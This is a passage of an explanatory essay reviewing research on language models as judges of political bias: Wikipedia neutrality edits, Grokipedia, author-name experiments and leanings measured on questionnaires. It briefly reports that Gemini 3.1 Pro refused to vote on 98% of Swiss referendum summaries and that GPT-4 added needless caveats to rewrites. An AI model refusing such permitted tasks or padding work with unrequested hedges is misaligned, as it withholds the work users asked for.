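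The models did best on sentences with a giveaway word, such as "brilliant" or "excellent". Relying on such words led to errors when a sentence attributed them to someone else. One edit reported that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a "hypocrite", and GPT-4 flagged it for stating an opinion as a fact, although it only described the advertisement. An auditor who used such a model on political news would penalise reporters for quoting politicians.

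All three models date from early 2024 or before, so their scores are out of date. In *An LLM-based methodology for the automatic detection of bias*, Salas-Jimenez, Ojeda-Trueba and colleagues (2026) tested Llama and Gemma, two families of open models, on DuoWikiBias, a cleaned-up collection of Wikipedia edits that they translated into Spanish. Prompts that guided the models' reasoning did substantially better than simple instructions. The best result, an F1 score of 0.796, came from combining one of those prompts with a conventional classifier and a procedure that makes a model unlearn biased sentences. This is a smaller advance on 64% accuracy than it looks, because calling every sentence biased gives an F1 of 0.67 when half of them are. The method also required training on editors' past decisions, which is much more than showing a model the policy.

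Leading models from 2026 still apply different thresholds. The four judges that Vlahos and colleagues used were given the same eight clauses, but they agreed exactly on only 24% of articles, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.40. Their labels were usually within one step of each other, so they differed more in strictness than in which way they judged an article to lean. Those articles have no human labels, so nobody can tell which judge was closest to Wikipedia's editors.

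### Past edits as an answer key

Some of the low accuracy may come from flaws in the labels. Each label reflects one editor's judgment at one moment, and the models received each sentence without the rest of the article. One of the sentences labeled biased that was hardest for the models begins, "they can see far over the great plains of illinois", and few people would guess what an editor had found wrong with it.

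The researchers who built the corpus estimated that 94.4% of its changes concerned bias. Mislabeling in the other 5.6% can't explain much of the models' inaccuracy. Even if the models had called all of those sentences neutral, correcting the labels would raise accuracy by only 0.056 × 0.5 ≈ 0.028, or about three percentage points.

The neutral labels are less reliable, because an editor who fixes one phrase may not have checked the rest of the sentence. One entry stated that a clinic offering acupuncture and herbal medicine "can treat" many health conditions. An editor made the claim stronger by changing this to "treats". The corpus still labels the new sentence neutral, so a model that flagged it would be marked wrong for applying the policy correctly. The three models were less accurate on neutral versions (53%) than on biased ones (63%), partly because GPT-3.5 flagged nearly everything.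 Salas-Jimenez and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the edits in some of the corpus's pairs only correct style or grammar. Even in the cleaned-up collection, they found "neutral" sentences that were still biased.

Past edits are therefore a reasonable guide to what a Wikipedia editor would change, but a poor guide to whether a sentence complies with the policy. Ashkinaze and colleagues would have preferred labels from a panel of Wikipedia editors, who are hard to recruit. If the panel members worked separately, their labels would also show how often experienced editors disagree, which would help in judging the models. A score of 64% would be respectable if two editors agreed only 70% of the time, but very low if they agreed 95% of the time.

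### Rewriting biased sentences

GPT-4 did better when the researchers told it that a sentence was biased and asked it to fix the wording. They gave it 200 sentences that editors had corrected and had it rewrite each one four ways: with or without first writing a critique, and with or without an instruction to change as little as possible. On average, it removed 79% of the words the editors had removed, but only 37% of the words it removed were ones the editors had removed too. It changed about 14 words per sentence, compared with the editors' four, and it mostly added words, whereas the editors mostly deleted them.

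Asking GPT-4 for restraint made more of its deletions match the editors', but it also missed more of the deletions they had made. The most restrained version included 67% of the editors' deletions, and 47% of its deletions matched theirs. The least restrained included 89%, but only 29% of its deletions matched. Some of the extra changes undid the correction. An editor had deleted "noted" from a description of the photographer Mathew Brady. One of GPT-4's versions also deleted it, but then added that Brady was "widely recognized for his contributions to photography".

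Even so, when 147 American crowd workers compared pairs of rewrites, one by an editor and one by GPT-4, without being told which was which, they chose GPT-4's version as more neutral about 70% of the time and as more fluent 61% of the time. In a pilot that allowed ties, workers called 21% of pairs comparable and preferred GPT-4 in the rest by a similar margin.

Fluency may account for part of this preference. GPT-4 corrected grammar and smoothed out clumsy phrases, and a well-written sentence can seem fairer than a clumsy one that makes the same claim. GPT-4 also added hedges. Two of the researchers checked 48 rewrites and found no invented facts but a number of needless caveats, such as a reminder to verify a software feature in the official documentation, which sound impartial without correcting anything. In other cases the crowd may have been right. For the herbal-medicine clinic, GPT-4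 wrote "claims to treat" in one version, which fits Wikipedia's policy better than the editor's "treats".

The comparison is also weaker evidence about experts than it seems, because no Wikipedia editors rated the rewrites. It compares the crowd's judgment with that of whichever editor fixed each sentence, and other editors might have agreed with the crowd.

If the two groups really disagree, whose view should count depends on what the audit is for. An editor accused of breaking Wikipedia's policy can fairly ask to be judged by people who know how Wikipedia applies it. A publisher who wants readers to find an article fair has good reason to ask them. But readers see only the finished sentence, so someone also has to check each change against the sources, and checking 14 changed words takes longer than checking four.

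### Softened headlines and partisan readers

The crowd workers had no particular stake in most of the sentences they rated. Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, tested a tougher audience. They took ten MSNBC opinion headlines that conservatives distrusted and had OpenAI's o3-mini soften them. Each participant saw a random mix of original and softened headlines, each with the short description that ran under it.

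In the first experiment, o3-mini could only swap emotive words for milder ones. It changed the headline "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act is a license to discriminate" to "Trump's new criticism of the Civil Rights Act is a permission to discriminate". In the second, it could reframe the whole headline, and it changed the same one to "Trump's recent stance on the Civil Rights Act viewed as permitting discrimination". Each experiment included 176 conservatives, and the second also included 172 liberals.

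The researchers also gave o3-mini each participant's age, sex, race and attitudes, and had it answer the same questions as that person. The table shows how far the rewrites moved conservatives' ratings on seven-point scales.

| | Real conservatives | Simulated conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Word swaps: perceived bias | −0.09 (not significant) | −0.44 |
| Word swaps: trust | +0.05 (not significant) | +0.27 |
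| Reframing: perceived bias | −0.34 | −0.96 |
| Reframing: trust | +0.37 | +0.54 |

The simulated conservatives responded to the milder words, but real conservatives did not. Feroz and Kunst repeated the simulation with five other OpenAI models, including GPT-5, and all five gave the same wrong result. Reframing did work on real conservatives, though less than o3-mini's simulation predicted. Real liberals also trusted the reframed headlines slightly more, by 0.16 points, whereas three of the six models predicted that liberals would react against them. An editor who has a model soften a headline and then asks a model how readers will react will probably get an overly optimistic answer.

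The second experiment's prompt asked for "a conservative communication style", so its results don't show that neutral headlines win trust. The rewriting also seems to have changed the substance. The original description stated that an executive order made it easier for businesses to discriminate. The reframed version described the order as meant to simplify hiring regulations, which "could" permit discrimination. In a separate check, conservative raters judged that a factual claim had changed 38% of the time, compared with 24% for the word swaps. If the original claim was true, the new version breaks Wikipedia's rule against stating facts as opinions.

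The experiments are also a reason for caution about the crowd's 70% preference for GPT-4. Another 100 conservatives who saw the original and word-swapped headlines side by side rated the softened ones as less biased, by about four points out of 100, but participants who saw only one version of each headline noticed no difference. GPT-4's raters also compared two versions side by side, with the changes marked, while encyclopedia readers see only one.

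### Grokipedia

Elon Musk took machine rewriting much further in October 2025, when his company xAI launched Grokipedia with about 885,000 articles. He considered Wikipedia too liberal and called it "Wokepedia" (Adair, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*). He promised a more complete and more balanced encyclopedia, but still had Grok copy hundreds of thousands of Wikipedia's articles, which the licence allows, and add, modify and delete material. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) found that the first release had longer articles and many more citations than Wikipedia, but also more citations to questionable sources, and some to conversations with Grok.

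The four judges that Vlahos and colleagues used gave a little support to Musk's complaint about Wikipedia, rating it as somewhat more favourable to politicians whose parties support LGBT equality and immigration. But the parties' ideological positions explained 22% of the variation in ratings of Grokipedia's articles, compared with 6% for Wikipedia's. The judges rated Grokipedia as most favourable to politicians from economically right-wing parties, and less favourable to those whose parties support LGBT equality.

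In *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, Koch and Posztos (2026) used a different method to compare Grokipedia's and Wikipedia's biographies of 1,614 American politicians. A classifier, a smaller model trained to label political text, estimated how likely each sentence's author was to support conservatives and how likely to support liberals. An article's lean is the average difference between these two probabilities across its sentences. In February 2026, Grokipedia's version was further right than Wikipedia's for 89% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats.

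That looks like favouritism towards Republicans until the politicians' own views come in. For the 1,022 with voting records in Congress, the researchers fitted a line to the gap between the two encyclopedias:

shift to the right = 0.067 + 0.227 × ideology

Ideology here is a score based on votes, running from about −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative). The shift is zero at a score of −0.067 / 0.227 ≈ −0.3. Grokipedia's biographies therefore tend to be to the left of Wikipedia's for politicians more liberal than that, and to the right for everyone else. Koch and Posztos suggest that Grok may write about each politician as that politician's supporters would. They also found no extra shift for Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent heavily.

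Their leading example shows how hard it is to separate slant from description. Mike DeWine, the governor of Ohio, signed a law in 2019 that banned most abortions after a heartbeat is detectable. Wikipedia reports the signing plainly, while Grokipedia's sentence begins "A longstanding pro-life advocate". Those words raised the classifier's probability that the author supports conservatives from almost 0 to almost 1. "Pro-life" is the movement's own name for itself, but the phrase also tells readers something relevant about DeWine. The researchers acknowledge that the classifier can't distinguish taking a side from describing one. Some of the stretching could arise because Grokipedia's articles contain more about politicians' beliefs, although it persisted among the articles closest in length to Wikipedia's. The comparison also takes Wikipedia as the starting point, which Musk disputes.

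Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, counted 32 errors in Grokipedia's 5,600-word biography of him and none in Wikipedia's 700-word one. A second Grokipedia article mixed him up with a baseball player of the same name. He still thinks Grokipedia often adds context that Wikipedia lacks and can bring balance to articles that need it. Wikipedia's article about him contains no criticism of his work, which an auditor could reasonably count as a slant in his favour.

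Wikipedia's rules bar Adair from editing his own biography, but other people can add the criticism, and anyone who objects can argue with them in public. Grokipedia's readers can only submit a suggestion for Grok to accept or reject. In the first months it typically decided within about three minutes. In *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, DiResta and Robertson (2026) used the site's public logs to find that the decisions stopped around 24 April 2026. By August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting on the pages they sampled. The logs had also become unreliable after an apparent mass rewrite in March, listing some accepted corrections as rejected even where the article still contained the change.

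One frequent contributor wrote that a member of the xAI team had acknowledged his complaint but could not tell him when reviews would resume. According to Adair, Grokipedia started updating again in late September. Vlahos and colleagues point out that Grokipedia offers no definition of neutrality of its own. A politician who thought a Grokipedia biography was slanted therefore had no published rule to cite, and for five months could not get an answer.

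## The same words under a different author's name

A reader who learns that an article comes from Grokipedia may judge it differently from the same article in Wikipedia. A judge model may do so too, and a source-cue experiment can find out. The experimenter keeps the text fixed, changes only the stated author and compares the verdicts:

effect of the cue = average verdict with the name − average verdict without it

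Since the words are identical, any difference beyond the model's usual run-to-run variation comes from the name. The experiment needs no answer key, so it works even when nobody agrees on the right verdict. But it can't show which of the two verdicts is better, because an author's name can be misleading or can help clarify what the text means.

### Austrian manifestos with the party names changed

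In 2018 the political scientists Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik and Thomas Meyer ran this experiment on people. They took 200 statements about immigration and integration from Austrian election manifestos, removed the party names, and had ten coders mark each statement as positive, negative or neutral about immigration. One coder might read "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" with no party named, while another read the same sentence beginning "We Greens". The other labels were the Social Democrats (centre-left), the People's Party (centre-right) and the Freedom Party (far right).

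In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and two versions of Meta's Llama 3. Each model got the coders' instructions and labelled all five versions of every statement ten times.

Each model's answers were mostly consistent from run to run. Krippendorff's alpha was close to 1 across the Llama models' ten runs and averaged 0.78 for GPT-3.5, the least consistent model. Agreement between models was much lower, at about 0.61 for all four and 0.55 for the two OpenAI models. Agreement with the human coders ranged from 0.43 for GPT-3.5 to 0.56 for Llama 3.1. GPT-4o's agreement with the coders also depended on the party label. It was 0.68 when the statements were attributed to the Social Democrats and 0.37 when they were attributed to the Freedom Party. Testing GPT-4o only on statements labelled Social Democratic would therefore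 greatly overstate its reliability on the rest.

Adding the Greens' name to a statement made the models 13.9 percentage points more likely to call it positive, while adding the Freedom Party's name made them 17.2 points more likely to call it negative. Both shifts match the parties' reputations, and the human coders' ratings changed in the same directions.

The centrist parties' names affected the models but had no detectable effect on the people. The Social Democrats' name made a positive label 6.7 points more likely and shifted the labels of all four models. The People's Party's name shifted every model except GPT-3.5 towards negative labels. When GPT-4o had called a statement neutral without a party name, adding the Social Democrats' name changed its answer to positive in 18% of cases and to negative in none. People changed about as many neutral labels to positive as to negative, which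 looks more like ordinary inconsistency than an effect of the name.

### Why the Green label is worth 14 points or 46

Vallejo Vera and Driggers also give a much larger figure for the Greens' name, using the same kind of regression that Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer had used for human coders. The name raised the probability of a positive label by about 46 percentage points for the models, compared with 22 for the human coders.

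Both of the models' figures come from the same answers. In the regressions, the probability that a model labels a statement positive is

P(positive) = 1 / (1 + e^(c − b))

where c is the threshold that a statement has to pass to count as positive, and b is the push from the party's name (zero if there is no name). One regression treats all 200 statements as interchangeable. The other gives each statement its own starting point, and its result describes a statement in the middle of the range. Putting the published estimates into the formula gives:

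| | c | b | No name | Greens' name | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All statements pooled | 0.33 | 0.56 | 42% | 56% | +14 points |
| A mid-range statement | 1.78 | 2.19 | 14% | 60% | +46 points |

By the second regression's estimates, a model would call that mid-range statement neutral about 77% of the time if no party were named, so a party's name could easily change the answer. The pooled figure also includes statements whose wording leaves little doubt about the answer. For example, one manifesto proposed incentives for people from migrant families to train as teachers, which is positive about immigration whichever party proposes it.

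The 14-point figure measures how far party names would distort the totals for a whole set of manifestos. For the author of one vague sentence, the effect is closer to 46 points. Only the 46 is comparable with the human figure of 22, and comparing 14 with 22 would lead to the wrong conclusion that people relied on the names more than the models did.

The matched comparison may still exaggerate the difference between people and models. Each person saw each statement under only one label, so comparing labels also meant comparing people, who disagree for many reasons. This noise makes a name's effect on any single answer look smaller. Each model judged every version, and the researchers took its majority answer from ten runs, which removes much of the noise.

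In the journal version, *LLMs as annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025) told the models to ignore the party. The names still changed the labels, and the favourable effect of the two left-wing parties' names grew slightly. The researchers also put party names on 200 statements from Austrian parliamentary debates and press releases, mostly about less divisive subjects, and the models showed no systematic difference between parties. The names seem to matter when a model has learned to associate a party with a particular stance on the subject.

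### Statements from "a person from China"

The largest experiment of this kind is Germani and Spitale (2025), *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, which appeared in *Science Advances* that November. Four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral Large) each wrote 50 short statements of "the right position" on each of 24 topics, including vaccine mandates, healthcare and the war in Ukraine. Each model then rated its agreement with all 4,800 statements from 0 to 1 under ten conditions, which produced 192,000 ratings. In the blind condition, the prompt gave no author. In the other nine, it attributed the statement to one of the four models, an unnamed model, "a person", or a person from the United States, France or China.

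In the blind condition, each model's agreement with every other model's statements averaged above 90%. Spitale concluded in the University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* that "There is no LLM war of ideologies." The evidence for that is weaker than the percentage suggests, because a request for the right position on a topic like mental health awareness tends to produce a moderate paragraph that other models are unlikely to disagree with. The models diverged where the statements were more pointed. On Taiwan's sovereignty, DeepSeek's agreement averaged 92% with its own statements and 56% with Grok's.

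Language models agreed less with the same statements when the prompt said that the author was Chinese. In Germani and Spitale's preprint *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), DeepSeek's agreement fell by 6.18 points overall compared with the blind condition, the largest fall among the four models. On Taiwan, Ukraine and Gaza combined, DeepSeek's agreement fell by 24.43 points, Grok's by 14.22 and o3-mini's by 2.64. Mistral's fell by 4.51, which was not statistically significant. These three topics make up an eighth of the statements, so they account for about 3 points (24.43 / 8), or half, of DeepSeek's overall fall. Naming a Chinese author had no visible effect on environmental topics.

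The individual cases are more extreme. DeepSeek agreed 85% with a statement in favour of recognising Taiwan as an independent state when its author was "a person", and 0% when its author was "a person from China". Its explanation for the zero was that the statement conflicted with the One-China principle, which a Chinese person would be expected to support. Grok agreed 95% with a statement advocating universal public healthcare when its author was "a person", and 0% when the author was American, on the ground that the statement didn't fit the American healthcare system.

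Germani and Spitale argue that the models treat people as sharing their government's position and rate the statement against that position, rather than being hostile to Chinese people as such. The American example supports them, since hostility to China wouldn't explain it. So does the Gaza example, where DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements attributed to Chinese authors. If they are right, naming an author's country changes the standard the model applies. Dissidents would be marked down most, while a Chinese writer who repeated Beijing's line on Taiwan might not be marked down at all.

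The experiment asked models how far they agreed with a text, not whether it was slanted. A model can disagree with a fair article, so the 24 points may not apply directly to a bias audit. But the experiment does show that a few words about an author can change what a model compares the text with.

### Newer models

Neither experiment used models that are current in late 2026, and later studies have mixed results. In *Geopolitical alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked four somewhat newer models to rate two dull policy proposals from 0 to 100. One was for a shared digital customs platform and the other for a shared system for reporting cyberattacks. The only change between versions of a proposal was which government was said to support it. In the table, the first number is the average score when the model gave only a number, and the second is the average when it also had to justify the score.

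| | United States | European Union | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.5 / 82.2 | 78.6 / 82.5 | 66.6 / 70.2 | 63.2 / 65.7 |
| Claude Sonnet | 72.0 / 72.0 | 72.0 / 72.0 | 54.5 / 53.9 | 56.9 / 49.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0 / 85.0 | 83.0 / 81.2 | 49.9 / 69.2 | 36.2 / 52.2 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 85.2 / 74.8 | 83.5 / 74.5 | 84.8 / 61.5 | 81.0 / 47.8 |

DeepSeek scored the four governments similarly when it gave no explanation, but it marked down China and Russia heavily when asked to explain its scores. Germani and Spitale's prompt also asked for an explanation, so their result is consistent with this one. Gemini's penalties, by contrast, were smaller when it gave reasons. Auditors often ask for reasons because they make a verdict easier to check, but the request can change the verdict. The test used only two policies and ten runs for each combination of policy and government,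 so the pattern matters more than the exact scores.

In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) tested three models from this autumn: Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. He changed only the filename of four texts he had written and collected 10,944 ratings of writing quality from 0 to 10. On average, Claude and Gemini rated "Document_from_Chen" 0.05 points lower than "Document_from_Sergey", and GPT rated them equally.

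Some effects on single texts were larger than those averages. Gemini gave Chen 0.24 points more than Sergey for an answer to an economics exam question, but 0.35 less for a passage from a popular book. Across all six filenames, Claude's average score for the book passage varied by up to 0.85 points, nearly half the 1.9-point gap between its highest-rated and lowest-rated texts. Effects that cancel out might not matter in an audit that reports only totals, but they would matter to whoever wrote the book passage.

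Popov's small averages don't show that the effect Germani and Spitale found has disappeared in newer models. He tested a first name instead of a nationality, and his texts were about subjects such as junior chess in Wales, where nobody expects someone named Chen to hold a particular view. The Austrian models also showed no systematic difference between parties on less divisive subjects. Someone still needs to test the current models on political statements with political labels.

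Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, had two open models review 165 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, with the authors' affiliations hidden, prestigious or obscure. Qwen's average scores were 7.43, 7.44 and 7.38, and Pixtral's varied just as little. But with the affiliations hidden and only the text to read, both models also gave nearly the same average, between 7.0 and 7.2, to papers that human reviewers had clearly rejected and papers they had clearly accepted. Because the two models barely responded to a paper's quality, their steady scores are weak evidence that models in general ignore its author.

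### When the author's name is evidence

Vallejo Vera and Driggers point out that a judge may be right to use a party's name. "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants" could be a promise of help or a threat of deportation, and a reader who knows which party said it can make a good guess. The raters in the global-warming study described earlier also struggled with statements whose meaning depended on the speaker. If an auditor wants to know what an ambiguous sentence means, and the judge's beliefs about the author are accurate, hiding the name removes useful information.

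This defence gets weaker as the text gets clearer. The statement on Taiwan called for recognition of an independent state, and the author's nationality couldn't change what that meant. Nationality is also much poorer evidence of an author's views than party is, because a party sets out its own policies in a manifesto, while being born in a country doesn't mean agreeing with its government's foreign policy.

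The defence also fails when the audit is meant to find out where an author stands. Suppose the Freedom Party softens its position on immigration between two elections. If the judge uses the party's reputation to interpret the vague sentences in the new manifesto, it will label them negative, and the audit will wrongly show no change.

Whether the author's name matters to a verdict of bias depends on the reference standard. An auditor who applies a rule against judgemental wording doesn't need to know who wrote the text, but one who applies a community's norms may need to know whether the author belongs to it, since a phrase that members use affectionately can be an insult from an outsider.

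Chupilkin's two proposals show how hard it is to decide when a supporter's identity should affect the score. With Claude, Russian support lowered the score of the cyberattack system far more than that of the customs platform, which scored only 1 point lower with Russian support than with American support. That difference is defensible, because a country with access to reports of attacks could exploit them. Gemini took 48.5 points off the customs platform for Russian support, which is harder to justify for a plan to reduce paperwork. Chupilkin accepts that trust in a government can affect whether a policy works, but he objects that the models consider it without being asked and don't disclose how much weight they give it.

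### Hiding the name and running the text twice

The simplest safeguard is to withhold names from the model, as the Media Bias Detector and Asserson's team both did with publishers' names. The auditor has to delete the name, since telling a model to ignore it doesn't work reliably. Replacing it with a made-up name isn't safe, because names can affect scores even when they don't indicate an author's politics. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), attributing an answer to named people lowered its ratings by 0.07 to 0.15 points, whereas Popov found that a person's name in the filename tended to raise them.

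Deleting the byline is rarely enough to hide a text's source. Alharbi also had to remove acknowledgements and reference lists, which can reveal who wrote a paper but also help a reviewer judge it. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer removed gender-sensitive language, presumably because in Austria it would have suggested a left-wing party. In a bias audit, such edits soon remove the word choices that the auditor wants to examine.

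A text can still reveal its author's politics after the name is removed. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o could guess if people on two discussion sites were Republicans or Democrats. From a single text it did only moderately well, with F1 scores of 0.62 to 0.65, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. Combining its most confident guesses about each Reddit user brought the score to 0.80, even with posts in political forums excluded. References to Tesla or Taylor Swift helped the model guess. An auditor may therefore be able to hide the politics of an unknown writer by blinding a single article, but a columnist's collected work is much harder to disguise.

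An author's politics are easy to detect in openly political writing. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) examined a model's internal activity as it processed 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. On a single direction in that activity, a random Republican tweet would score higher than a random Democratic one about 94% of the time. This shows that the model's activity contains information about the author's party, but not that a model acting as a judge would use it against anyone.

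Style can also affect scores when no author is named. Popov ran a second study with 90 texts written by models from the three companies. Under a neutral filename, Gemini scored Google's texts 0.55 points higher than its general strictness and the other judges' scores would predict. GPT scored OpenAI's texts 0.34 points higher than predicted, while Claude scored Anthropic's 0.28 points lower. This could happen without the judges recognising the author, because a model may give higher scores to prose that resembles its own. Hiding the author's name can't remove that effect.

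The University of Zurich suggests running each text twice, with and without the source, and checking the results with a second model. This is easy and catches the obvious cases. The auditor also needs to repeat the blind run, because some verdicts will change by chance. Suppose that adding the authors' names to 1,000 articles changes 50 verdicts from neutral to biased and 20 from biased to neutral. If a second blind run changes 20 in each direction, the names probably account for about 30 of the new verdicts of bias. The press release carried by the German science news service idw also recommends a structured rubric to keep the model focused on content. That may help, but the Austrian models had definitions and examples of positive and negative statements, and the party names still changed their judgments.

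If the two runs differ only slightly, the author's identity may not affect the judge's label, or the judge may have already inferred the author's politics from the text, so that the name added nothing. Putting a false name on the text can help separate these explanations. If a Green statement gets a harsher label under the Freedom Party's name, the judge is responding to the name. If the label stays the same, the name had no effect on that text, but the judge could still be reacting to the politics it inferred from the words.

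## Do a model's political leanings reach its verdicts?

A model that has worked out an author's politics may still judge the author fairly. Critics of AI audits often doubt this because chatbots lean left, and Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that users overwhelmingly see them that way. But leaning left can mean that a model chooses left-wing answers on a political questionnaire, writes text that favours the left, or puts the centre too far to the left when it judges other people's writing. A bias audit depends on whether the model does the last of these, and evidence of the other two doesn't establish that it does.

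A lifelong Labour voter can usually tell that a Labour leaflet is partisan. To say which party an article favours, readers need to know what the parties stand for, and agreeing with one of them needn't get in the way. Opinions can do more damage when the question is whether the article is fair. People who hold a view firmly may take it for common sense, and then a text that assumes it seems neutral to them. A judge with this problem has its zero in the wrong place:

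score = position of the text − position the judge treats as neutral

Suppose positions run from −50 (left) to +50 (right), and a judge treats −10 as neutral. It will rate a balanced article +10 and call it right-leaning, and it will call an article at −10 neutral. So if a model's left-wing opinions affect its verdicts, it should rate articles further right than they are, which is an error an auditor can look for.

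### Questionnaires and referendums

Models tuned to follow instructions have usually scored left of centre on political questionnaires. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, reviews results from dozens of models and several countries. One study in the review, however, found models to the left on the environment and welfare but to the right on law and order, and another found that the results swing when researchers reword the prompt.

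Barmettler tested whether the lean extends to real decisions. The study first used Smartvote, a website that matches Swiss voters with candidates by asking 75 policy questions, such as whether Switzerland should have a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. Barmettler put the questions to many models and compared the answers of 66 with those of 184 members of the Swiss parliament's lower house. All 66 models, Chinese and Western alike, fell in a small region to the left of the parliament's average. They generally agreed most with the Social Democrats and the Greens, and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party.

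The second test used 48 federal referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026. Nine leading models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, read the official summary of each proposal and voted yes or no. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to vote on 98% of them, which left eight to analyse. On Smartvote, these eight had agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with Die Mitte, a centrist party. On the referendums, they agreed with Die Mitte's voting recommendations 22 points more than with the Social Democrats'. A model's position on Smartvote did not predict which way it leaned on the referendums, though eight models are too few to rule out a connection.

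Some of the votes had little to do with left and right. Grok voted yes on only three of the 48 proposals, rejecting 91% of the progressive ones and 94% of the conservative ones. Mistral voted yes on eight. Measuring how often a model agrees with each party can make this tendency look like a political leaning, because a model that rejects nearly everything will agree most with whichever party opposes the most proposals.

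Memory may also have helped the models match the results. GPT-5.4 matched the actual result in 47 of the 48 referendums, most of which took place before its release. Barmettler found no significant drop in matches for votes held after a model's release, but the samples were small. Memory also seems a possible explanation for the shift towards the centre parties, though Barmettler argues that it could not be. A model that repeated the results would agree most with the party that had been on the winning side most often, which in Switzerland is usually a party of the centre.

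Even if memory explains part of the shift, the same models showed different leanings on the two instruments. Their answers to one kind of political question poorly predicted their answers to another. Judging whether a news article is slanted is a different task from either, so auditors need evidence from models that are judging texts.

### A balanced text that scored left

*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) provides a small test of judge models. It puts chatbots into political role-play, for instance as a resident whose city has declared itself a sanctuary for immigrants, and has three judge models score the replies. Each judge rates ten traits from 0 to 20. Five count as left-wing, such as egalitarianism, and five as right-wing, such as attachment to tradition. The researchers subtract 10 from each rating, multiply by a weight and add up the results to get a total from −100 (entirely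 right) to +100 (entirely left).

To check the judges, Khetan and Khetan gave them three control texts, one clearly left-leaning, one clearly right-leaning and one balanced. The average scores were +50.1, −62.3 and +15.5. The judges had no trouble telling the texts apart, which is enough for an auditor who only wants to find obvious partisans. An auditor who wants to say how far a text leans also needs a neutral point, and these scores suggest at least three:

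| Neutral point | Left text | Balanced text | Right text | A text that scores +5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, the middle of the scale | 50.1 left | 15.5 left | 62.3 right | 5 left |
| −6.1, halfway between the partisan texts | 56.2 left | 21.6 left | 56.2 right | 11.1 left |
| +15.5, the balanced text | 34.6 left | neutral | 77.8 right | 10.5 right |

The writer whose text scores +5 leans left by two of these standards and right by the other. The scale's designers meant zero to be neutral. The halfway point between the left and right texts treats the two camps alike only if those texts were equally extreme. Using the balanced text assumes that its writer got the balance right, and Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* points out that moderate opinions are political positions too.

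Khetan and Khetan observe that the judges penalise right-wing text strongly and don't place neutrality at the centre. The judges' leanings could be the reason, but so could the scoring formula. It counts "nuanced pragmatism" as a left-wing trait, with a weight of +0.875, and "moral certainty" as a right-wing one, with a weight of −1. A balanced text will usually show plenty of nuance and little certainty. Suppose an impartial judge gives it 18 for nuance, 5 for certainty and a middling 10 for everything else:

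(18 − 10) × 0.875 + (5 − 10) × (−1) = 7 + 5 = +12

That accounts for most of the +15.5 without any political leaning on the judge's part. The judges' agreement also suggests that the formula explains the score. The researchers picked the judges for their different politics. Of the models they tried, Grok 4.1 was the furthest right and GPT-4.1 mini the furthest left, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in between. If each judge measured bias from its own political centre, their scores for the balanced text should have spread out, but the standard deviation was only 1.59 points.

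The result for the right-wing text is just as hard to interpret, because that text may have been more extreme than the left-wing one. A stronger test would use many pairs of mirror-image texts that readers from both parties had matched for strength, and a rubric that doesn't treat nuance as left-wing or right-wing. The problem with the rubric also affects the benchmark's main results. Seven of the eight chatbots scored to the left of zero, but so did the balanced text, so some of their apparent lean may come from the scale.

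### Choosing the less biased article

Kennedy and colleagues came closer to asking models for a verdict of bias in their 2025 study that described coverage of the Respect for Marriage Act. They had seven small open models write Democratic and Republican articles on 1,000 political topics. Each model then read pairs of its own articles, without being told how they were produced, and picked the one it preferred. All seven picked the Democratic article more often, from 52% of the time for Cohere's Command R to 76% for Microsoft's Phi-4.

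A model can prefer an article without judging it less biased, so the researchers also asked the models which of the two articles was less biased. The answers matched the models' preferences fairly consistently on political topics, but less so on economic ones. Models that preferred the Democratic article therefore also tended to call it less biased, as we would expect if their idea of the political centre were shifted to the left.

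But the models may have judged their own articles correctly. A model whose training data represents Republican writing mainly through its most strident examples might produce a caricature when asked for a Republican article and something more measured when asked for a Democratic one. It would then be accurate to rate the Republican article as more biased, and the fault would lie in the model's writing. Kennedy and colleagues acknowledge that one side's text might merely appear less biased, and leave the question open. Having each model judge articles by human partisans would remove this problem.

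The same study shows that a model can recognise neutral writing without choosing it. For economic headlines, the models wrote socialist, capitalist and neutral versions. When the researchers gave them the human annotators' guidelines and asked them to pick the neutral version, the models agreed with the annotators 68% to 85% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. When they could choose the version they preferred, they picked the neutral one only 27% to 40% of the time. An auditor should therefore ask about neutrality and define it, because a model asked which article is better may answer from its own preferences.

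### Labels on 12,000 news articles

News written by people gives a fairer test of the predicted error. In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) had nine models label 12,000 articles as Left, Center or Right. AllSides supplied the reference labels, and the sample had equal numbers of each label. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, matching 48% of the labels (kappa 0.22). GPT-5 matched 47.5%, and Mistral's small Ministral 3 did no better than chance.

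Only Llama 3.1 labelled articles too far to the right, an error most of the models should have made if left-wing opinions had shifted where they place the centre. The commercial models' most common error was labelling too many articles Center, which is lenient towards both sides and makes outlets look more alike than they are.

The models may have scored low without misreading the articles, because AllSides' three labels are coarse and the researchers could not confirm that their prompt matched the guidance behind those labels. Most of the commercial models agreed much more closely with one another than with AllSides, so they may have been applying a shared standard of their own.

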